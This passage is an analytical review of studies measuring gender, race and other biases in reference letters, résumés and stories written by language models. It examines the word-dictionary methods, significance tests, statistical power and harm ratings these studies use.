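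Wan and Chang report that counting words from agentic and communal dictionaries was right only 46.65% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A program that called all 373 test sentences communal would get the same score, since 174 of them were communal. The dictionaries therefore seem to have matched almost no words in these single sentences, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method works on whole letters.

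The table shows the percentage of agentic sentences in the reference letters.

| Group | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59.9 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| White women | 55.1 | 48.5 | 58.3 |
| Black men | 56.7 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| Black women | 52.3 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Hispanic men | 57.6 | 54.4 | 60.5 |
| Hispanic women | 53.0 | 46.3 | 53.8 |
| Asian men | 57.4 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| Asian women | 52.6 | 48.5 | 57.0 |

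All three models wrote the most agentic letters for White men, and within every racial group they wrote more agentic letters for men than for women. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance, though Wan and Chang don't report significance tests for these figures. It is less certain which group received the least agentic letters. It was Black women for ChatGPT and Llama 3 and Hispanic women for Mistral, but ChatGPT's figures for Black and Asian women are only a quarter of a point apart.

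The differences were larger in some of the professor reviews. In Llama 3's reviews, 47.4% of the sentences about Asian men were agentic, compared with 30.0% of those about Black women.

#### Comparison with human writing

Wan and Chang conclude that the models' texts are more gender-biased than texts written by people, but their data only partly support this. They found no public collection of human-written letters, so they substituted the biography-based letters from the 2023 study, which language models had also written. In human-written biographies, the share of agentic sentences was 5.1 points higher for men than for women. The gap was 5.4 points for Mistral, 4.2 for ChatGPT and 4.3 for Llama 3. Only in professor reviews did all three models show a larger gap than people, with 3.3 to 5.8 points compared with 0.9 in real students' reviews.

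The substitute letters are more useful for comparing prompts with and without a biography. The gap between men and women was 2.3 points when the prompt included a biography, and 4.7 to 5.4 points when it gave little more than a name, age, race, gender and occupation. Information about a person may roughly halve the gap, but this is only a rough estimate because the two sets of letters came from different models or model versions.

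#### Is there an extra penalty for Black women?

Wan and Chang also conclude that bias is much greater for combinations of race and gender than for either alone. They measure bias as the variance between groups in the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. For reference letters, however, this variance was higher for gender alone than for the eight combined groups in ChatGPT (43.6 against 32.2) and Mistral (59.1 against 45.6). Only Llama 3 showed the reverse (44.9 against 49.9). Variances for different numbers of groups aren't directly comparable, because even if race made no difference, the same gap between men and women would produce a higher variance with two groups than with eight.

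Black women's letters are less agentic than White men's because the separate differences for race and gender add up, with no sign of a further penalty for the combination. In ChatGPT's letters, White women are 4.8 points below White men, and Black men are 3.1 points below White men. Together, these differences predict a gap of 7.9 points between Black women and White men, and the actual gap is 7.5. For Mistral and Llama 3, the same calculation predicts 11.0 points, while the actual gaps are 7.2 and 10.2.

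## Reference letters measured with word dictionaries, from ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-5

OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since ChatGPT wrote the letters for Kelly and Joseph. Two studies from American medical schools come closest to a before-and-after comparison. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) tested letters that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the summer of 2023. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) tested letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote in October 2025. Both teams counted words with the same program, and Mao and colleagues reused four dictionaries from the earlier study.

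### How LIWC scores a letter

The program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has more than 100 built-in dictionaries, each for a category such as achievement or politeness, and researchers can add their own. For most categories, the score is the percentage of a text's words that are in the dictionary. A 300-word letter with six achievement words would score 2 for achievement.

The categories overlap, as they do in Wan and colleagues' dictionaries. Mao and colleagues list "accomplished" as an example of achievement words, positive-tone words and words that referees should include.

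Category names can be misleading. "Communication" includes the word "writing", so a letter that opens with "I am writing to recommend" gets a point for communication regardless of the applicant. Kaplan and colleagues compiled a dictionary of "words to avoid" from published advice to referees and treat these words as a sign that a letter raises doubt. But their examples include "hardworking" and "helpful", which are at worst faint praise.

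Researchers can also read the same word category in opposite ways. Kaplan and colleagues expected more auxiliary verbs, such as "can" and "has", in men's letters, because verbs indicate action. Mao and colleagues found more of them in women's letters and suggested that they might be a form of hedging.

The most confusing category is "clout". Kaplan and colleagues give this formula for it:

we-words + you-words + social words − I-words − swear words − negations − differentiation words

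Differentiation words include "but" and "else". LIWC converts the result into a percentile from 1 to 99. Psychologists derived the clout measure from studies of people interacting. It is supposed to reflect the writer's status and confidence, so a letter with a high clout score doesn't necessarily portray the applicant as influential.

In a letter about somebody else, the clout score depends heavily on pronouns, because LIWC counts "he" and "she" as social words. If a referee writes "Anna runs the laboratory, and Anna trains the students", changing the second "Anna" to "she" raises the score without adding any praise. The social referents category has the same problem. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the category with "family" and "friend", but social referents make up about 10% of the words in Mao and colleagues' letters, or some 30 words per letter, and most of these must be pronouns.

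### ChatGPT-3.5 with 200 names

Kaplan and colleagues used the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century. Research assistants asked ChatGPT for one letter for each name with each of six prompts, opening a new private browsing session every time to imitate ordinary use. Another 200 letters, for James and Mary, brought the total to 1,400. The researchers preregistered all three studies.

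The only information the prompts gave about the applicant was a name. Three were short requests for a letter, and the other three were longer versions of them. Kaplan and colleagues compared the men's and women's letters on 28 categories and applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table shows which differences remained significant in three of the dictionaries they made.

| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words | Words to avoid |
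|---|---|---|---|
| Research position | no difference | no difference | more for women |
| Early career award | more for men | no difference | no difference |
| Kind colleague award | more for men | more for women | more for women |
| Research position in Colorado | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Career achievement award for a biological scientist | more for women | more for women | no difference |
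| Award for a hardworking and compassionate colleague | more for women | more for women | more for women |

Kaplan and colleagues report that women received more "communal or doubt-raising" language on four of the six prompts, a figure that combines the last two columns. Communal words alone were more common for women on three prompts and never significantly more common for men, so the communal half of the stereotype has some support.

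Agentic words showed no consistent gender difference, as they were more common for men on two prompts and for women on two others. Achievement words also varied by prompt. Letters for men used more of them for the early career award, and letters for women used more for both of the longer award prompts.

Later summaries omit this detail. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from 2025, describes the study as finding significantly more agentic terms in letters for men, and counts it among the 15 of 16 studies (93.7%) that confirmed gender bias.

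The published excerpts also show a simpler pattern than the data. In letters for the early career award, ChatGPT praised Abigail for her humility and willingness to help others, and Nicholas for his technical expertise and groundbreaking discoveries. But letters for this award showed no significant gender difference in communal words. When the researchers combined the communal dictionary with the words to avoid, the total was slightly higher for men, but the difference was not significant after correction.

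#### Mary and James

The 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James again came from the early career award prompt. Mary's letters contained more communal words and more agentic words than James's. When Kaplan and colleagues used the same prompt with 200 names, the women's letters contained fewer agentic words than the men's. As with Kelly and Joseph, ChatGPT may have been responding to something about the two names other than gender.

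There may also be a technical explanation. The researchers split James's letters into four batches of 25 and tested whether some batches varied more than others. They found significant differences in word count and in 12 categories. If all 100 letters had come from the same process, one or two such differences would be expected by chance. The categories overlap, so the 13 results aren't independent, but they suggest that something besides the name and the prompt affected the letters.

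Five assistants each generated about 40 letters per prompt from their own ChatGPT accounts. If some of them handled mostly women's names and others mostly men's, a difference between accounts or days would look like a difference between genders. That apparent gender difference could even reverse from one prompt to the next. This is a guess, because the article doesn't explain how the assistants divided the names.

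#### The clout result

The study's most consistent result was that women's letters scored higher on clout, on five of the six prompts and usually by a wide margin. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT adopts a paternalistic tone when it writes about women. They connect this with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are admirable but need more powerful men to protect them.

The clout score may mostly reflect how often ChatGPT wrote "she" or "he" instead of repeating a name. Only the prompt about a hardworking and compassionate colleague produced no clout difference, and it was also the only one for which women's letters contained significantly fewer social referents than men's. They also contained fewer personal pronouns, which is consistent with this explanation. Counting names and pronouns separately would show whether it is correct.

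### ChatGPT-5 with 30 pairs of prompts

Mao and colleagues wrote 30 descriptions of an applicant to an orthopaedic surgery residency and their relationship with the referee. Each description had two versions, one about Hannah and one about Eric, that were identical except for the name and pronouns. ChatGPT-5 wrote one letter for each version. The researchers deleted the chat after every letter and turned off ChatGPT's saved memories so earlier requests couldn't affect later ones.

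Two weeks later, they repeated the experiment with the name Alex in every prompt, so only the pronouns indicated gender. They analysed both sets of letters with paired t-tests, which compare the two letters in each pair rather than the two groups as a whole.

The letters showed no sign of the usual stereotype. Agentic words made up 2.15% of Eric's letters and 2.11% of Hannah's. Hannah's letters were slightly longer, so both averaged about six and a half agentic words per letter. Communal words made up 0.88% of Eric's letters and 0.86% of Hannah's. "Words to avoid" were equally common in both, at 1.17%. The letters for Alex showed no significant difference in any of these categories either.

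Four other differences had a p-value below 0.05, three in the first analysis and one in the second.

| Category | Names | Men | Women | p | p in the other analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | Hannah and Eric | 9.82% | 10.48% | 0.005 | 0.917 |
| Auxiliary verbs | Hannah and Eric | 4.17% | 4.67% | 0.045 | 0.899 |
| Communication | Hannah and Eric | 0.59% | 0.80% | 0.047 | 0.929 |
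| Prosocial words | Alex | 2.79% | 3.27% | 0.003 | 0.917 |

Mao and colleagues conclude from these results that ChatGPT's letters contain "nuanced and systematic" gender differences. They interpret the extra communication words as a sign that ChatGPT presents women in terms of their relationships with others. But the difference is less than one word per letter, and the category includes "writing".

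They also suggest that the extra auxiliary verbs may indicate hedging. LIWC measures hedging more directly with its "tentative" category, which contains words like "may" and "almost". Hannah's letters scored slightly lower on it than Eric's.

#### Are the four differences real?

Mao and colleagues tested 32 measures in each of two analyses. Two of the measures, words referring to men and words referring to women, only served to check that the program worked, which leaves 30 tests per analysis that could reveal something about bias. With a threshold of 0.05, about 3 of these 60 tests should come out significant by chance. The researchers found 4 significant results. If all 60 tests were independent and ChatGPT treated men and women exactly alike, 4 or more would still turn up about a third of the time.

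The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and none of the four p-values below 0.05 would pass a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Bonferroni would lower the threshold to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, and the smallest of the four is 0.003. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the three smallest p-values in each analysis are 0.0017, 0.0033 and 0.005. The three smallest in the first analysis were 0.005, 0.045 and 0.047, and the two smallest in the second were 0.003 and 0.124.

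The last column of the table is a stronger reason to doubt the differences than the corrections are. Every difference found in one analysis was absent from the other, where its p-value was about 0.9 or higher. The prosocial result is the most interesting of the four, because the category includes words like "loyal" and "dependable" and the difference fits the stereotype. Its p-value of 0.003 would be good evidence if Mao and colleagues had tested only that category, but Hannah's letters contained no more prosocial words than Eric's.

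Mao and colleagues propose that a name and pronouns together signal gender to ChatGPT more strongly than pronouns alone. This could explain why more categories differed in the first analysis but not why the prosocial difference disappeared, whereas chance explains both.

#### What 30 pairs can detect

These results don't show that ChatGPT-5 is unbiased. With 30 pairs, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The gap in agentic language that Wan and colleagues found in ChatGPT's letters from biographies was about half that size. Mao and colleagues would have needed roughly 150 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small.

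A rough 95% confidence interval, estimated from the published averages and p-values, runs from about one agentic word fewer in Hannah's letters than in Eric's to slightly less than one more. Communal words are rarer, and the data don't rule out Hannah's letters containing a quarter more of them than Eric's. Mao and colleagues argue that differences too small for their study to detect are unlikely to sway a reader, which is plausible but untested.

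Kaplan and colleagues reported strong clout differences, meaning more than 0.6 standard deviations, which would be about 7 points in the ChatGPT-5 letters. The ChatGPT-5 study was large enough to rule out a difference of that size in Hannah's favour. Her letters averaged 74.9 and Eric's 74.4, and the confidence interval extends only to about 5 points in her favour.

### A difference that the word lists miss

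A letter or résumé can reveal someone's gender without using more agentic or communal words. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) showed this with German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 each wrote 1,200 résumés, one for each pair.

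The researchers counted words from German agentic and communal lists and found no consistent difference between men and women. They then removed the names and personal details and converted gendered job titles to a common form, for example changing both *Fachmann* (male specialist) and *Fachfrau* (female specialist) to "Fach-mann/-frau". They trained a classifier to predict the gender of the original name from the remaining words, and tested it on résumés from profiles left out of its training data.

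The classifier was right 83% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini and 67% for the middle-sized Qwen model, compared with 50% for random guessing. It used only about five words on average for GPT-4o-mini. The most useful word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered form and Gemini tended to use *Profi* (professional).

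This reflects markedness rather than a stereotype about character. *Fachmann* is the ordinary German word and *Fachfrau* is less common, so a model that uses *Fachmann* for men but avoids *Fachfrau* will write *Fachkraft* for women. That choice remains visible when the two gendered forms are merged. Nobody reading *Fachkraft* would think less of the applicant, but a screening program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to treat it as a sign that she is a woman. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether that happens.

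A few words came closer to a stereotype. The middle-sized Qwen model used *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented) and *Sport* more often for men. But the classifiers could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with an accuracy between 50% and 57%.

The same could be true of English letters. Mao and colleagues did not train a classifier on theirs, so Hannah's and Eric's letters may have been distinguishable despite their similar LIWC scores. This particular trace would probably be weaker in English, which has fewer gendered nouns.

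### Have newer models become less biased?

ChatGPT-3.5's letters showed significant gender differences in about half the categories or more on some prompts, while ChatGPT-5's showed none that survive a correction. The change of model may not be the only reason, because the prompts changed too. Kaplan and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 only a name, so it had to invent the applicant. Mao and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 a description to work from, and the letters in Wan and Chang's study suggest that such information may roughly halve the gap between men and women.

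An early study supports this explanation. *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024) tested ChatGPT with descriptions of men and women, identical except for gender, who were applying for residencies in otolaryngology, the treatment of ear, nose and throat conditions. A calculator scored the letters for words associated with men or women. Women's letters scored 39.15% for male-associated words and men's scored 37.85%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.77). The applicant's school, research and other activities did affect the wording.

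| Study | Model | Information in the prompt | Agentic and communal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | name only | more communal for women on three of six prompts, agentic mixed |
| *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* | ChatGPT, by early 2024 | description of the applicant | no significant difference |
| Leininger and colleagues (résumés) | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3 | job-matching profile | no consistent difference |
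| Mao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | description of the applicant | no significant difference |

Only one study in the table found a clear difference, and it was also the only one that gave the model just a name. Either the age of the model or the amount of detail in the prompt would explain this. Wan and colleagues found a gap in letters based on biographies, but they had enough letters to detect much smaller differences.

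Other studies of letters add little. *Bias Perpetuates Bias* found more "compassion" and "empathy" in ChatGPT's letters for female surgeons and more "reputation" and "skill" in those for male surgeons, but it compared only three letters for women with three for men. If a word occurs in three of the six letters, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three are the women's by chance alone. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, varied the gender and race suggested by names. Its abstract reports that details as small as a last name changed the content of ChatGPT's letters, but gives no figures.

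A null result for ChatGPT-5 is little evidence about its competitors, because even models of the same age can differ. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, had models summarise the care records of 617 older people in London, each in a male and a female version. Of two models released in 2024, Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, while Gemma showed larger ones than two models from 2019. Gemma's summaries focused more on men's health problems and more often played down women's needs.

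Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a standard questionnaire on sexism and had them write reference letters for men and women. Models that agreed with more sexist statements tended to write less gendered letters, the opposite of what we would expect if the questionnaire worked. This negative correlation could be due to chance, because there were so few models and several came from the same families, but the result doesn't support using the questionnaire instead of analysing letters.

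#### Compared with human referees

A model might also look unbiased because human-written letters are themselves close to neutral. Mao and colleagues cite a systematic review by Burkhart and colleagues that found no significant bias against women in human-written letters for orthopaedic residencies. In neurology, *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* compared 239 letters for women with 192 for men and found no significant gender differences in its main analysis. Judged by word counts, ChatGPT-5's similar scores for Hannah and Eric are therefore not an improvement on what referees in these specialties already write.

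ChatGPT's letters distribute praise more evenly than human ones. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025), medical faculty rated letters without knowing that AI had written some of them. The AI letters averaged 4.17 for weaker candidates and 4.13 for stronger ones, while the human letters averaged 2.85 and 3.63. The study covered only seven applicants and ten raters, according to AAMC's *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*.

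Kaplan and colleagues had found the same uniformity. They planned to compare the emotional tone of men's and women's letters but gave up because nearly every letter had the highest score. If a model praises everybody in much the same terms, differences between men and women may shrink along with differences between good and mediocre applicants. That would make the letters fairer by one measure but less useful for choosing among applicants.

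Researchers could fairly easily test for change over time directly, because Kaplan and colleagues published their prompts and all 1,400 letters. They could send the same six prompts with the same 200 names to a current model and run the same dictionaries on the results. Mixing men's and women's names within every session and account would also show whether the reversals in the 2023 letters had anything to do with gender.

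## Stories about a character with one assigned trait: 650,000 stories in ten languages

A story leaves more up to the model than a reference letter does, including almost everything about the main character. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) gave GPT-3 prompts that introduced a character and analysed the stories it wrote. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts, and also compared the words describing each character with lists of words for qualities such as appearance and power. When the character was feminine, GPT-3 wrote more about family and appearance and portrayed her as less powerful, even when the prompt used a verb that suggests high power.

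People's stories have a similar slant. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compares GPT-3.5's stories with stories people posted on Reddit in response to the same prompts. Both sets of stories linked female protagonists more with appearance and less with intellect.

Models also differ from people in how often they write female characters. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear that announces it must go to the river. The models made the animal feminine in 2.2% of the 23,800 stories and masculine in 40.6%, and used neutral pronouns or none in the rest. When people continued nearly the same story, 13.4% made the animal feminine and 39.9% masculine. The models used "he" about as often as people did, so their greater use of neutral wording came almost entirely from using "she" less.

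All this research concerns gender. So does the work of Muthukumarana and colleagues, who varied the child the story was written for rather than the character. *StereoTales*, by Le Jeune and colleagues, covers 19 attributes, including religion, income, education and immigration status. Six of its seven authors work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in finding faults that standard tests miss. The team has published the stories, code and ratings, so other researchers can check the results.

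### From one assigned trait to a full profile

The 19 attributes have 79 values in total, such as "woman", "Buddhist" or "low income". The researchers combined each value with 36 situations, from playing golf to robbing a grocery store. Native speakers translated the resulting 2,844 prompts from English into nine other languages. Each of 23 models answered every prompt once in each language, producing about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each.

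Because every value appears in every situation, the situations can't explain why one group's characters differ from another's. But several of the situations involve hardship, such as applying for food stamps, which probably makes poor characters more common overall than in ordinary stories.

The prompt assigns only one trait but also asks for a story that "reveals many details about the character's socio-economic background". It suggests 13 kinds of detail, including sexual orientation, religion and immigration status. Few users would write such a request, and a model that follows it will mention traits it would otherwise have left out. But the model still chooses the specific traits, so if it has to give a banker a religion, it can make her Christian, Hindu or Jewish.

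Three small models then read each story and filled in a form with 19 attributes of the character. An attribute was marked "unknown" if the models disagreed or the story contained no clear evidence for it. The models were instructed not to infer one attribute from another, such as marital status from age.

This step may be a weak point, because the models used to read the stories are also language models and may share the stereotypes under study. If a model inferred from a character's job as a builder that he had little schooling, the results would show a link that wasn't in the stories. The researchers checked 30 stories in English and French by hand, but none in the other eight languages. The models' answers matched theirs on 86.5% of attributes, were "unknown" on 8.7% where the researchers had found an answer, and were different on 4.8%. The share of different answers rose to 13% for immigration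 status and professional field.

The "unknown" entries can also distort the results, because writers tend not to mention unmarked traits. If stories mention when a character is transgender but not when one is cisgender, transgender characters will make up too large a share of the characters with a known value. The researchers saw no such imbalance in their 30 stories, but 30 is a small sample for rare traits.

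### Testing which traits occur together

For each model, the researchers counted how often each assigned trait occurred with each of the other traits. The result is a contingency table, with a row for each value of one attribute and a column for each value of another. Here is an invented example for a model that wrote 100 stories about each gender.

| Assigned gender | Administrative job | Other job | Total |
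|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Man | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Non-binary | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| All | 36 | 264 | 300 |

The first test is whether jobs depend on gender. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if gender and job were unrelated. They estimated this probability by random simulation and applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They also required a Cramér's V of at least 0.3 if either attribute has only two values, with a lower minimum for larger tables. In the example, V is 0.39, so the table passes.

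The second test covers individual pairs of values, such as "woman" and "administrative job". If the 36 administrative jobs were shuffled at random among the 300 characters, women would get 12 of them on average, and the chance that they would get 30 or more is less than one in a billion.

Each table yields many such pairs, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. It works like Benjamini-Hochberg but uses stricter limits, which makes it valid even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because a character with an administrative job can't also count as a nurse. The correction divides each Benjamini-Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of tests. A table of three genders and eleven professional fields has 33 pairs, so its limits are about four times stricter.

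Finally, the pair needs a lift of at least 2. Lift is the share of characters with the second trait among those assigned the first, divided by its share among all characters in the table:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

In the example, 30% of the women have administrative jobs, compared with 12% of all characters, so the lift is 2.5.

#### What the lift requirement hides

A trait that occurs in more than half of all stories can't have a lift of 2. If 60% of a model's characters have a low income, the largest possible lift for low income is 100/60, or 1.67, even if every immigrant in its stories has one. The main analysis therefore can't detect stereotypes that involve very common traits.

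This affects gender in particular. Le Jeune and colleagues report that about 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women and about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. If those shares also held in the stories where the prompt assigned a job, no job could have counted as linked to women for GPT-5.4 or to men for GPT-5 Mini. The test found a link from administrative work to women in only six of the 23 models. In a separate analysis without the lift requirement, the link appeared in all ten languages.

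The requirement also removed a link from being Muslim to being an immigrant. The link appeared in all ten languages in the separate analysis and had an average harm rating of 4.3 out of 5, but its lift was only about 1.6.

At the other extreme, a very high lift can come from very few stories. The highest in the main list is 116.7, for a link between being a child and being asexual in one model's stories. The six age groups had equal numbers of prompts. If children had also made up a sixth of the characters in the table, asexuality could have been at most six times as common among children as overall (a lift of 6), even if every asexual character was a child. A lift of 116.7 means that children made up less than 1% of the table. Nearly all the stories about children must have dropped out because they didn't mention sexual orientation. At most 18 of the model's 360 stories about children can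 have remained, and probably far fewer.

### What the models linked

The researchers found 784 associations when they pooled the languages and 1,469 when they analysed each language separately. Many were the same, leaving 1,580 distinct associations. They counted an association as harmful if a panel of British participants gave it a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. By that standard, 118 of the 784 pooled associations (15%) were harmful.

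Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones. The table shows some of the harmful ones. Its last column gives the raters' majority view on whether the pattern is common in reality.

| Assigned trait | Trait that became more common | Models (of 23) | Lift | Average harm rating | Common in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
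| Low income | basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 | yes |
| Non-binary | job in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 | yes |
| Unemployed | homeless | 15 | 3.7 | 4.1 | yes |
| Christian | basic education | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 | yes |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 | no |
| Jewish | job in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | no |
| Job in agriculture | illiterate | 5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | yes |
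| From Oceania | basic education | 4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | no |
| Woman | administrative job | 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | yes |

The direction of an association matters because the prompt assigns one trait and the model chooses the other. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a near-perfect score on BBQ, linked finance and Jewishness both when the prompt assigned a job in finance and when it assigned a religion.

*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) also assigned characters traits other than gender and recorded which gender the models chose. It used stereotypically male or female traits in roughly 150,000 children's stories. Adding traits of either kind generally made the choice of gender less biased than a neutral prompt did. This suggests that a single assigned trait may bring out a stronger stereotype than a fuller description would, but the stories came from only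 five models.

#### How widely the models share them

Le Jeune and colleagues write that a quarter of the harmful associations occurred in at least half of the models, but they give 20% in an appendix. The lower figure matches their published list, in which 24 of the 118 associations occurred in at least 12 models and 32 occurred in only one.

Six harmful associations occurred in all 23 models. One links non-binary people to the arts. The other five connect low income with basic education, basic education with manual work (in both directions), poor health with disability, and conservative views with retirement. These associations are mostly about class, health and age, and several describe conditions that are correlated in real life. The link between finance and Jewishness is a more familiar kind of prejudice, but no more than 12 models produced it in either direction.

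The researchers conclude that the models probably learned the shared associations from similar training data. That is plausible, but the models all answered the same prompts, which could also push them towards the same traits.

#### Larger and better models

Large models had about as many harmful associations as small ones. The median number was 34 for small models, 30 for medium-sized ones and 33 for large ones. Models with higher ratings on Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, tended to have slightly more (Spearman correlation 0.48, p = 0.027).

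Better models could have more significant associations even if their stereotypes were no stronger. A model that follows the prompt closely mentions more of the requested details, so fewer entries are "unknown" and the tests have more data. The counts also don't reflect the strength of an association, since a lift of 2 and a lift of 8 each add one.

Google's models had 35 to 45 harmful associations and Alibaba's 33 to 44, compared with 22 to 33 for OpenAI's, 27 or 28 for Mistral's and 21 to 38 for Anthropic's. With at most six models per company, these differences are only suggestive.

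### Differences between languages

The language of the prompt strongly affected where the characters came from. In Hindi, 84% of characters with a known origin were from southern Asia, and in Portuguese, 80% were from South or Central America. In English, 37% were from South or Central America and 33% from North America.

Because of these differences, the researchers dropped the lift requirement when they compared languages and instead required each association to be significant in at least two models. In Hindi, for example, Southern Asian origin could never have had a lift above 1.2.

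The number of different harmful associations varied only moderately between languages, with 171 in Italian, 170 in Dutch, 157 in Arabic and 150 in English. This number had no clear relationship to the amount of web text in each language.

The associations varied more. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages, while benign ones were more widespread. For example, the stories linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages with ties to developing countries, but conservatives were disproportionately retired in all ten languages.

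Some of this variety may be due to small samples. Each model wrote only 36 stories per assigned trait in each language, and stories that don't reveal the other trait don't count. A real association of moderate strength could easily be significant in two languages and narrowly miss significance in the other eight. Associations with rare traits such as illiteracy are especially hard to detect, so they will tend to look more specific to a few languages than they are.

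The similarities between languages are better evidence that culture plays a part. For each pair of languages, the researchers divided the number of harmful associations found in both by the number found in either, and they used the results to group the languages. French, Italian and Dutch formed a group in 81% of 1,000 repetitions with randomly resampled associations. Dutch isn't a Romance language, so the similarity can't come just from related grammar or vocabulary. Spanish and Portuguese formed a pair in 41% of repetitions, which may reflect the many Latin American characters in both sets of stories.

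#### Local majorities and minorities

Before running the tests, the researchers listed the majority and some minorities for each language. They predicted that a model would produce fewer harmful associations about a group in a language where it is the majority, and more where it is a minority. For each model, they compared the number of these associations in each such language with the average in other languages.

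Some results fit the prediction well. In English, the median model produced 2.6 more harmful associations about Latin Americans than it did on average in the comparison languages. In French, it produced 1.7 more about people from sub-Saharan Africa.

The researchers conclude that the models are "cultural chameleons" that adopt the prejudices most prominent in each language, but their full results are more mixed. Of the 30 tests with enough data, excluding those about Christians, 11 fit the prediction, 1 went against it and 18 found no significant difference. None of the eight tests for Muslims as a minority found an increase, but these tests were weak because Muslims were listed as a minority for so many languages that only Portuguese and Arabic remained for comparison.

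All ten tests about Christians went against the prediction. Models produced more harmful associations about Christians in the seven languages where Christians are the majority, and fewer in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. These ten results amount to one finding because they all compare the same two sets of languages.

The researchers' explanation is that the word "Christian" leads models to portray a particular kind of Christian. In the English stories, 46% of Christian characters came from South or Central America, 78% had low incomes and 42% did manual work. The harmful associations concerned poor education and illiteracy rather than faith. The explanation is reasonable, but Latin Americans were common among English-language characters in general, and several of the situations involve poverty. The study tests traits two at a time, so it can't separate the effect of religion from those of origin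 and income.

### Who decides what is harmful

The harm ratings came from 247 people living in the UK, half of them women and 90% White. They read one-sentence summaries of the associations, not the stories themselves. One association, for example, was that characters with low incomes were more likely than others to have only a basic education. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and said whether they thought the pattern was common in reality. Each participant rated 50 associations, so each association got about eight ratings.

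The researchers call a median of 4 a conservative standard because it requires a majority to see harm. With seven or eight raters, though, one person's answer can decide whether a link counts as harmful. The link from rural life to retirement counted as harmful even though its average rating was 2.9, so the raters were sharply divided.

Some of the ratings are also puzzling. The raters gave the link from city life to childlessness an average of 4.3, higher than either link between Jewishness and finance. They gave the link from childhood to homelessness 1.6, among the lowest scores. Perhaps they found a story about a homeless child sad rather than prejudiced. Individual ratings are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

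A British panel is also a questionable judge of associations in ten languages. British raters may miss local stereotypes, and the list of attributes leaves out caste. The researchers chose a single country because people from different cultures would disagree more, and they argue that the number of harmful associations is a lower bound. But raters can also see harm where local readers would not, and the ratings don't show which mistake is more common. The panel included only about ten Black and eight Asian participants, so members of many of the groups in question had little say.

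#### Ratings by the models

The 23 models rated the same associations, and their average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the panel's. This agreement is stronger than it seems, because each panel average comes from only eight ratings and is therefore imprecise. Judging by how much the raters disagreed with one another, even a perfect predictor of British opinion would reach a correlation of only about 0.8.

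The models and the panel gave the same verdict, harmful or benign, 77% of the time. But 85% of the associations in the main list were benign, so a rater who called everything benign would have agreed with the panel more often, about 85% of the time.

On average, the models rated associations involving income, education, religion, age and immigration 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did. They rated gender associations 0.12 points more harmful. The researchers suggest that developers have concentrated on gender when training models to avoid bias. The differences were small but similar for models from American, European and Chinese companies.

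Every model also produced some associations that it rated as harmful. This resembles the gap between recognising a stereotype in a BBQ question and avoiding it in free writing. But the models rated a statistical summary of thousands of stories, which they don't have when writing an individual story.

### Associations that match reality

The panel thought 26 of the 50 associations it rated most harmful were common in reality and 18 were not. For the other six, there was no majority or most raters didn't know. These are opinions rather than statistics, and some may themselves be stereotypes.

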